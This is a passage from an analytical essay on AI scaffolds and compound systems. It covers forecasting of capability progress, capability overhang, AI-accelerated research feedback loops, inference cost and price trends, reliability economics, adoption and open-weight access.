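| Step-by-step prompting | To reason without being asked | Only the extra inference compute |
| Retrieval | When to search and what for | The documents and the rules on who may see them |
| Testing | To write tests and act on the results | The computer that runs the code |
| Teams of agents | When and how to divide a job | The software that runs the subagents |
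| Memory | What is worth writing down | The stored notes |

A procedure is most likely to move into the model if it helps with many people's tasks and the developer can score the results automatically. Planning a piece of software meets both conditions. An insurer's private procedure for settling claims probably doesn't, even if a model could easily learn it, because only that insurer would benefit and the developer may never see the procedure run.

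Permissions, such as a hospital's rules about which doctor may see a record, should stay outside the model even if it could learn to follow them. A database that never sends a forbidden record gives a firmer guarantee than a model trained to refuse, and the hospital can change who has access without retraining the model.

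## What gains outside the model do to the pace of progress

Even if a later model makes a scaffold unnecessary, the scaffold has given people a capability early. Whether it also changes the speed of progress depends on whether the gain happens once or keeps growing.

### A head start or a faster pace

Suppose effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods, grows fivefold a year. Someone then builds a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, so it helps as much as ten times the training compute would. The capabilities it helps with arrive earlier by

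ln(10) / ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years

The head start is the same whether a capability is three or ten years away, and progress afterwards is no faster than before.

Now suppose that scaffolds multiply effective compute by 1 today, which adds nothing, but that this multiplier doubles every year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year instead of fivefold, which is 43% faster on a log scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications.

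| Effective compute needed, compared with today | Models alone | One-off gain of 10 | Gain that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 2.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 years | 7.2 years | 6.0 years |

New scaffolds raise the rate of progress only if their advantage over bare models grows. If the best scaffold each year gives a tenfold gain over that year's bare model, systems stay 1.4 years ahead of models but improve at the same rate. Goemans and colleagues expect the advantage to grow for complex systems, but the teams of agents that Gao and colleagues retested lost most of their advantage with a newer model.

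A one-off gain can easily look like a faster pace while it is happening. If developers take a year to adopt the tenfold scaffold, effective compute grows 50-fold in that year, which is about 2.4 times the usual speed on a log scale. The next year, growth returns to fivefold, and anyone who extrapolated from the first year would have predicted far too much growth.

This makes real trends hard to read. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on that index to April 2024, and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, so some of the acceleration probably comes from a prompting technique that moved into training. That may still be a one-off gain, though two years is a long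 time for one. Developers may have spent those years scaling up a kind of training that started from a small base, and that catch-up has to end eventually.

The problem gets worse with less data. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the Anthropic model Claude Mythos Preview, discusses Anthropic's estimates of the change in its models' growth on the index. If the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it breaks one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. But Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, and one strong model after a break fits a single jump just as well as a lasting change in the growth rate.

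### Counting the same gain twice

When a model learns a technique that a scaffold used to supply, a forecaster can count the gain twice, once for the scaffold and once for the model. Suppose last year's model has an effective compute of 1 on its own and 10 with a scaffold. This year's model has five times the compute and has learned the scaffold's technique, so it reaches 50 on its own, and the old scaffold adds nothing.

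Bare models have improved 50-fold, but the best available system has improved only fivefold, from 10 to 50. Multiplying this year's 50 by last year's tenfold scaffold gain gives 500, which is ten times too high. Extending the 50-fold growth to next year would also be a mistake, because the model can't learn the same technique again.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. One estimate is threefold a year for the first stage of training. For the "entire stack" of methods, one estimate is 3.5-fold a year and another is tenfold. The tenfold figure may already include gains from reasoning or tool use, so adding a separate allowance for them could count them twice.

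The safest ways to measure progress are to track the best complete system at each date, or to track models in one fixed scaffold without adjusting further for the outside techniques they have absorbed. Tracking the best system gives a better picture of what people can do with AI, but it doesn't show where the progress came from.

### Capability overhang

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing models do and what they could do with better scaffolds or more inference compute. While it lasts, tests understate what the models can do. When someone finds a way to close this gap, everyone with access to the model can use it within days, without waiting for a training run. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings.

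In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such an overhang was a reason to worry less about improving agents early. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot, a small later investment could cause a large jump in capabilities. Early work on agents would use up easy improvements that people would otherwise find later, when more money was available and models were more powerful.

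He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also thought a later day was worth more, because more people would be working on the risks once these had become concrete. On his central guess, the trade is worthwhile if a later day is worth more than two days now. At 0.9, a later day needs to be worth only 11% more than a day now, and at 0 the trade is never worthwhile.

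A later slowdown can't offset this much of the speedup for every kind of progress, as Christiano acknowledged. If people speed up everything by a day, powerful AI arrives a day sooner, with no offset. He expected the offset to be larger than average in neglected areas, because they would grow most easily later, and smaller in heavily funded areas such as chips. Even so, he was only ambivalent about speeding up agents, and advised against doing it as a way to improve safety. He mainly wanted to defend publishing what agents could and couldn't do, since he thought people would handle the risks better if AI's abilities didn't surprise them.

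Several people who replied weren't convinced. One objection was that people who work on agents today use up easy improvements but also learn how to get more out of the next model, so the later slowdown could be less than half a day. Another was that the argument holds only if the next jump isn't the disastrous one. Others thought the answer depended on whether somebody was about to build the same agent anyway, since an early test would then do little harm.

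The most basic disagreement was over whether scaffolds would matter. Critics expected companies to train agents directly on long tasks, which would leave hand-built scaffolds with little to add. A defender of scaffolds pointed to Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft using a model it could access only through text. Voyager performed worse when its designers removed parts of its scaffold.

Both sides were partly right. Companies now train models to use tools and direct subagents, as the critics expected, and agents are no longer a neglected area. Ordinary coding scaffolds probably have little overhang left, since METR's plain loops do about as well as commercial products. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that more remains in tasks that fewer people have worked on. Training methods can have an overhang too, since reasoning training produced large gains in models of a given size, and no scaffold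 test would have revealed all of them.

### Scaffolds in forecasts

Forecasters have to decide which scaffold they are predicting for. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning little or much effort to bring out a model's best performance. Its method uses a straight line to predict a leading model's chat rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. The rating comes from people voting for the better of two models' answers. On past results from six ordinary benchmarks, the two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date.

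The low-elicitation forecast was based on 17 models run in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. So a 2024 model in a good scaffold had already beaten the score forecast for a much newer model in a simple one.

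The published scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, between 73.2% and 77.6% depending on the scaffold, fell between the two forecasts. The 33-point gap between the forecasts seems to have been far too wide. One likely reason is that later models learned to do what the better scaffolds had done for the older ones, and a curve fitted to the older models couldn't reflect that change.

Another weakness of the high forecast is that its data points come from different scaffolds, so any improvement in scaffolds during those years makes the curve steeper. If that improvement was a one-off, the forecast wrongly projects it forward. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts were much closer, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues suspect that people had put less work into scaffolds for it. If so, better scaffolds could still raise scores on Cybench despite the small gap.

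Forecasters who rely on academic studies face another delay. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models tested in studies in fields such as medicine and law with the best model publicly available at the time of each test. Across 12,668 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch's index, and it grew by about 4 points a year. (Starace cites 10.85, from what appears to be an earlier version with fewer papers.) At 15 points of progress a year, 10.45 points is about eight months.

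Most of these papers didn't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. Among the 746 that did give a date and had a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or under three months. Careful researchers may both record dates and use newer models, so the smaller figure may not apply to the other papers. A constant delay of eight months also produces a wider gap in points whenever the frontier speeds up, so the widening gap doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are getting slower.

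The audit measures the use of old models rather than poor scaffolds, though the two often occur together. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. To illustrate how such shortfalls might combine, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply several of them and get about 12% of frontier capability. They warn that four of the factors, including those for scaffolds and tools, come from comparisons in which the model also changed. The product therefore counts some model progress twice.

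Critics of METR's time horizons argued that its plain scaffolds missed much of the progress of 2025, when many programmers felt that Claude Code and Codex had improved as much as the models inside them. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) found no significant advantage for either product over METR's own scaffolds. It also mentions earlier trials, beginning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, that showed no major improvement.

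These trials matter more for judging the trend than the size of the gap in any one month does. If commercial scaffolds always doubled the time horizon, every milestone would come one doubling period sooner, but the slope of the trend would stay the same. METR would be underestimating the pace of progress only if the scaffolds' advantage had grown over time, and the trials show no sign that it did.

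They don't settle every question, because they leave out the programmer who would normally check and correct the agent's work. METR also hasn't tuned its scaffolds equally for every model. Starace notes that the paper behind the time horizons describes two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning for two models and less for the rest. Uneven tuning can distort the trend across models even if no single score is badly wrong.

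### Automated search for scaffolds

Models can also search for better scaffolds. In an automated search, a model reads a collection of earlier scaffolds with their scores and writes a new one as ordinary code. A program runs the new scaffold on a set of tasks and records its score. The new scaffold is then added to the collection, and the process repeats.

ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a 2024 research project, uses a loop like this to design agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code, so an improvement to its code can also help it make the next edit. The model inside it stays the same. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms in a similar way. *Co-Harness*, the 2026 proposal for alternating scaffold repairs with training, also changes the model between rounds.

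A search like this can use up an overhang much faster than a team of engineers could, but it's less clear whether it changes the long-run pace. If the model is frozen, the search can only find better ways to use what the model can already do, and the gains should shrink as the best arrangements run out.

The search also needs a reliable score, because it tends to select lucky scaffolds as well as good ones. Suppose a search tries 100 scaffolds that all solve 50% of tasks in the long run, and tests each on 50 tasks. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of the 100 will typically score around 68%. The search appears to have gained 18 points, but the winner would still solve about 50% of new tasks. With 1,000 test tasks, the false gain shrinks to about 4 points. A fair report therefore gives the winner's score on tasks that weren't used to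 choose it.

Adding more tasks doesn't help if the test itself passes bad programs, and a search that runs for thousands of rounds has many chances to find such a fault. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with research where checking an idea takes few resources, such as making models run faster or improving elicitation. They expect less help with new model designs, where checking takes more.

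When AI improves some processes but not others, it can produce what has been called a "growth spurt". Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a company's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient reduces the compute needed for the same output from 100 units to 55, so the whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process could never make the whole more than twice as efficient, because the other process would still use 50 units. Progress therefore speeds up for a while and then slows, unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

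### AI that speeds up AI research

Scaffolds could have a more lasting effect by speeding up AI research. Suppose better research agents give a one-time 20% boost to the speed of work on training methods. If that work had been making training three times as efficient each year, it would now make it about 3.7 times as efficient each year (3^1.2). The one-time boost would thus raise the growth rate of training efficiency. The higher rate may not last, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder.

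In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

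Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work gets done. If AI made 26% of the work instant and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because people spend time checking what the agents produce. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

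Direct estimates of the speedup vary a lot. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent, so they are weak evidence of the speedup over a whole week's work. They also depend on the model's guesses about how long the tasks would have taken without AI, since nobody did them by hand.

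METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument neglected how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

By August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on this estimate, since ten times a fourfold gain would be like having every researcher work 40 times as fast. The essay's guess is that speeding up researchers about fivefold would double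 progress. If so, a real fourfold gain would already bring Anthropic close to doubling its progress, which is a reason to ask whether the gain is really fourfold.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers led by METR's Tom Cunningham, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth of AI capabilities keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. Let A be the efficiency of training methods and C the capabilities of AI. In their basic model, the efficiency of training methods accelerates if

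s + a × b > 1

Here s is the percentage by which research output rises when existing methods are 1% better, holding AI's help constant. It is usually well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. b is the percentage by which C rises when methods are 1% better, and a is the percentage by which research output rises when C rises by 1%. Suppose s is 0.5, b is 0.6 and a is 0.5. Then s + ab is 0.8. AI is speeding up research, but because the sum is below 1, progress would still slow gradually if a company stopped adding people and chips.

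Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch index and find that the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening now, but they don't rule it out for the near future.

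The 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, the kind of evidence that METR and Redwood question. A gain of 9% a point compounds to fourfold over 16 points of the index. If the reports overstate the gains, the loop is further from the threshold than it looks. The 15% is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly training methods improve, and published estimates of that rate range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year even when they cover the whole stack.

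Thirty thousand agents would also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If new ideas still need large experiments, more agents will mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested. A shortage of people with good judgement about which ideas to try could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the threshold also leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI brings in more money to buy chips. That loop could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop couldn't do so alone.

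The gains from a faster development loop inside AI companies might not reach everyone else at the same speed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve training methods from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could improve quickly at the narrow abilities, where results are mostly easy to check, and slowly at the broad ones. Even very capable AI would have to wait for some results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relays an example from Anthropic that no amount of intelligence can reveal early what a drug does over decades of use.

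## Cost, reliability and the speed of adoption

Drug trials are an extreme case of a more general delay. An AI system that can do a job changes little until people can afford to run it many times and can rely on the results. Cost is a particular problem for compound systems because much of their advantage over a single model call comes from extra computation on every task.

### How many copies the chips can run

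A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later uses. A $1 billion training run adds ten cents to each of 10 billion tasks, but only one cent to each of 100 billion. Inference adds a new cost with every task. If a system uses a dollar's worth of computation per task, the hundred-billionth task still costs a dollar, and the chips running it can't do other work at the same time.

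Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which several Claude agents research a question together. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as chats. If every token takes the same resources, enough chips to run a million chats at once could instead run 250,000 agents or about 67,000 multi-agent systems.

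A team of agents has to perform much better than a single agent to justify its extra token use. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* puts the team's token use at 3.75 times the single agent's. If the test score counts successful tasks, the same chips would complete only about half as many tasks with teams as with single agents (1.902 / 3.75 ≈ 0.51). A team still makes sense for questions that one agent can't answer. Anthropic's example was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer.

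But the stock of chips grows quickly. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If its capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, the company with a million chats could run a million agents after about 11 months and a million teams after about 21. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models.

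Demand may grow even faster than this. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects a shortage if current trends continue, especially for agents, which work with long inputs. A shortage would raise the price of the best systems and push everyday users towards smaller models. Those users wouldn't necessarily be worse off than they are now, because small models are improving quickly enough to soon match today's best models.

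### Ord's argument and the reply

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered what would happen if developers improved AI mainly through inference compute. He expected the first human-level models to have less impact than people had assumed, and repeated this in a later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

An AI system might match an accountant who earns $60 an hour, but only by using so much inference compute that it costs $600 an hour to run. A few customers would still pay, perhaps because they need the accounts by morning, but most would keep their accountant. Society would therefore have some time to see what the system could do before it became common. This differs from the earlier assumption that a company could run huge numbers of copies cheaply once it had trained such a model.

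Ord's conclusion depends on how the computation is used. If the developer uses it inside the lab to train the next model, customers don't pay for it again with every task. A technique that later models learn in training can therefore go from very expensive to fairly cheap.

Ord later added a second argument, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out and answers. The argument starts from a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1, in which 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a maths exam from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning is roughly half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take about 100², or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning. If that holds generally, developers will have to rely on inference compute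 for much of their future progress, and users will pay for that compute each time they use a model.

The 10,000 figure rests on little data. OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's horizontal axis, and training methods have probably improved since o1. Epoch AI agrees that each use can be expensive at first, but doubts that it stays expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The cost of reaching it fell roughly threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

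Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of having AI do a given task generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, it would cost $10,000 and then $2,000. The trend could slow, because very small models may never become good general agents. It may also look faster on benchmarks than in real work, because developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, and such models tend to do especially well on benchmarks.

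This reply limits Ord's first argument but doesn't refute it. The $600-an-hour system would match the accountant's wage after one year at the faster rate and about 17 months at the slower one. So the first human-level systems could well have a small effect at launch, but the delay would be short compared with the time needed to retrain a profession or pass a law.

AI bills can also rise without AI becoming more expensive relative to human labour. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a system may use more computation because it now does larger tasks, which would take a person longer too. In a separate essay, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. If so, the price of computation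 isn't what stops people from using AI for most of these tasks.

### What the price data show

One way to compare costs over time is to fix a score and find the least spending needed to reach it, which METR (2026) calls "expenditure at fixed score". This measure is undefined for a system that can't reach the score at any price.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, applied this idea to models sold between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price, and kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on science questions and 12-fold on competition maths.

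The best estimate for software faults is a fall of nearly fivefold a year, but it is based on only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half. The evidence is therefore weakest for programming, which matters most here because compound systems are most established there.

The same study found that running the best available model was getting 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much computation, the record-setting run costs ten times more. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the run constant, models improved only about half as fast on the science questions.

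A more recent study by Epoch AI estimates that a fixed level of performance has become 13 times cheaper each year since 2023, on five tests of maths, science and games. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, prices fell by an average of 66% a quarter when a level first became possible, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. The study suggests this is because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, but it didn't test this explanation.

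In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu (2026) estimates a much slower fall in prices. Zhu estimated the capability of hundreds of models from their benchmark scores and compared it with their listed prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months, when strong new models entered the market, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have been in developers' training data, the estimates were between 29% and 32% a year.

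Zhu couldn't tell whether the price of a completed task, which matters more to a buyer, had fallen. His three estimates were a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%, and all were compatible with no change. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues measure costs for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's main index covers models across the whole market. Token prices can also miss savings that come from using fewer tokens. In the FrontierMath example, token use fell almost ninefold while the total cost fell threefold, so an index of token prices would have recorded a roughly threefold increase. Zhu's data include few of the models behind the 13-fold figure, so he doesn't claim to have tested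 it.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about electronic circuits, shows both patterns. The cost of reaching a given score fell sharply. But on questions that models had answered with full credit before 2026, the median cost of a full-credit answer fell only from 5.2 to 3.9 cents. Compared question by question, full-credit answers became more expensive, because their length grew faster than token prices fell. The large savings went to buyers who switched to a model that was just good enough.

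The last few correct answers are by far the most expensive. Getting about 88% of the 150 answers right cost under $3, or about 2 cents per correct answer. Going from 88% to 95% cost around $5 more, or nearly 50 cents per extra correct answer. The final 3.5 points cost another $20, or almost $4 per extra correct answer. So a company that needs nearly every answer to be right pays a lot more than one that can accept some errors.

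### When reliability matters more than price

Whether a system is worth using also depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose a person checks each result and does the whole job again if it is wrong. Let c be the cost of an AI attempt and v the cost of checking it, both as shares of what the person would charge to do the job, and let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds. The average cost is then

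c + v + (1 − p)

so using the AI saves money only if p is greater than c + v. The table starts from Redwood Research's figures, taking 3% as the cost of one attempt. The other rows are hypothetical.

| AI system | Total cost if checking costs 10% | Total cost if checking costs 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 3%, succeeds half the time | 63% | 103% |
| Costs 0.3%, succeeds half the time | 60% | 100% |
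| Costs 30%, succeeds 90% of the time | 50% | 90% |
| Costs 3%, succeeds 90% of the time | 23% | 63% |

Making the first system ten times cheaper hardly changes the total cost, so a forecaster can't infer a tenfold rise in use from a tenfold fall in price. Making the system ten times more expensive is worthwhile, however, if that raises its success rate to 90%. Sampling and testing can sometimes achieve this, which is the strongest argument for compound systems.

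The formula favors AI because it assumes that the checker catches every mistake, and tests often don't. It also leaves out the cost of connecting the system to a company's files and software. But a failed attempt may still be useful, for instance if a programmer needs ten minutes to repair a patch that would have taken two hours to write.

Some agents that operate ordinary computer programs are already priced low enough to affect adoption. In one of the tests in *cua-speedrun* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 59.9% of tasks at an average of $2.91 per attempt, or about $4.90 per success. That is about the cost of ten minutes' work by an office worker at $30 an hour. Once the cost of checking its work is included, the agent would save money only on jobs that take the worker longer than that. More computation doesn't always make the agent more reliable, since extra reasoning helped this model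 on one set of tasks but not on another.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the earlier study of imperfect tests, claim with good reason that adoption sets the pace of AI's effects. A new model can reach every customer on the day of its release, but a hospital may need years to change who signs off on a diagnosis. Even when a firm adopts AI quickly, other steps in its work may still cause delays.

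Suppose a software company's programmers write 15 changes a day and its reviewers can check 20. The company introduces coding agents, and the number of changes doubles to 30. Reviewers can still check only 20, so the number released each day rises by a third and the backlog grows by 10 changes a day. If the extra changes are harder to review, output could fall. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck.

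Falling prices can be a reason to delay adoption, because a better and cheaper service may be only weeks or months away (Tom's Hardware, *The price of AI is crashing*). Waiting is often sensible for a job that costs $50,000 today and may cost $5,000 next year. A company that has to reorganise its work first has less reason to wait, because it can start reorganising now and switch to a cheaper model later.

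Many people have adopted AI in some form anyway. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. This figure measures how many people hand work to AI, not how much they hand over, so someone who delegates one email a week counts as much as someone who has replaced a contractor.

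The claim is harder to defend where the systems aren't good enough yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees. Epoch AI is only one organisation, and its work is demanding, but the result suggests that high benchmark scores still overstate what a system can do in a job. A manager who turns down an agent because it fails half the time is making the calculation in the table rather than being slow to adopt it.

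Extra inference compute doesn't always close this gap. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the number at 7 million, but warns against concluding that 7 million people are about to lose their jobs. Current systems still can't do many tasks that people can, however much computation they use.

Adoption can also be very fast when the obstacles are small. Anthropic, for example, increasingly uses Claude in its own research, where staff know the tools well, can test much of the work automatically and don't need another organisation's permission. The speed of adoption therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task and on the system's reliability, so it isn't a separate limit that would hold however capable AI became.

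Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about work that AI can already do reliably, such as routine programming in a large bank, where permissions, old software and review take most of the time. For long jobs that are hard to check, unreliability is still the first obstacle. If reliability improved suddenly, firms that have already connected agents to their data could start using them for such jobs much faster than they adopted their first agents.

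### Which tasks come first

The earliest large effects should come in work that is frequent and easy to check and undo. The clearest case is fixing software that has good tests. Others are sorting invoices and searching public documents, where a person can compare the answer with the source. A company can start with a cheap model on the easy cases and pass the rest to a better system or a person. On *Razavi-Bench*, nearly two-thirds of the questions now cost about a cent each to answer reliably, so a buyer needs to spend more only on the others.

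A second group of early users has rare problems with very valuable answers. A chip company might spend $50,000 on a team of agents that finds a better circuit layout, because it can simulate the layout before manufacturing it and then use it in millions of chips. These users can pay the high initial price that Ord described. They may have the most capable systems a year or two before ordinary firms can afford to run them all day.

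Adoption will probably be slower in legal advice, medical treatment and loan decisions, except for parts such as finding precedents or summarising records. Checking the whole answer can take an expert nearly as long as producing it, and an error may hurt someone who never chose to use AI. Cheaper tokens will do little to speed adoption in such work until the systems make fewer mistakes or someone finds a quicker way to catch them. Adoption may come later still in business strategy, which is even harder to check.

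## Who gets access to advanced capability

For the first year or two, only rich customers may be able to afford a new capability. Who gets it after that depends partly on whether scaffolds weaken or strengthen the few companies that train the best models. Scaffolds could spread capability widely, because good systems are easy to copy and people can build them around models that anyone can download. But the best scaffolds may need the best models, and the same companies may make both, which could concentrate capability.

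### Cheap to build, easy to copy

Goemans and colleagues use software security as an example of dispersal. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Several outside groups have also built systems that help find flaws automatically. These groups needed expertise and some inference compute, but they didn't need to train a frontier model themselves.

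Companies may also find it hard to keep a good scaffold secret. Gundlach and colleagues note that the scaffold behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. They reason that such a leak matters most if the scaffold works well with many models, because it could then improve all of them. A scaffold that works well only with Claude is much less useful to someone without access to Claude.

In their paper for Georgetown's CSET, Schiestle and Imbrie recommend that the US government give outside researchers access to models and inference compute. Without that access, a university lab could copy a scaffold for free and still be unable to pay for the model calls.

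### Small models with more time

Extra inference compute can partly make up for a smaller model. Goemans and colleagues cite recursive self-aggregation, a method in which a model writes many solutions, combines groups of them into better ones and repeats the process. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

That is impressive for a model of this size, but o3-mini was far from the frontier. It was a smaller version of o3, and OpenAI had released it in January 2025, about six months before this version of the Qwen model.

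The method also saves memory more than computation. At two bytes per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop, while a 400-billion-parameter model needs about 800. But computation per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters a model uses, so a hundred answers from the small model need about as much computation as one answer of the same length from the large one. The method therefore helps a patient person with one computer more than a company serving millions of customers.

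Goemans and colleagues' other example is DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat Google's Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Even with 2.5 times as many tokens, its answers would be cheaper than Gemini's if each token cost less than 40% as much. Goemans and colleagues still consider Gemini 3 the better model in general, so these benchmarks cover only part of what Gemini can do. Google could also let Gemini use more tokens. Extra inference compute permanently narrows the gap only if the stronger model gains less from it, or if its owner decides the gain isn't worth the cost.

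### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points, so open models don't seem to be catching up overall.

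The lag in months can make the gap look smaller than it is. At 15 points a year, the frontier would take over six months, not four, to gain 8 points. One likely reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. If a company releases a much better closed model today, an open model that equalled yesterday's best is only a day behind but may be many points worse. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that, in a June 2026 comparison, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of hard benchmarks. This matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

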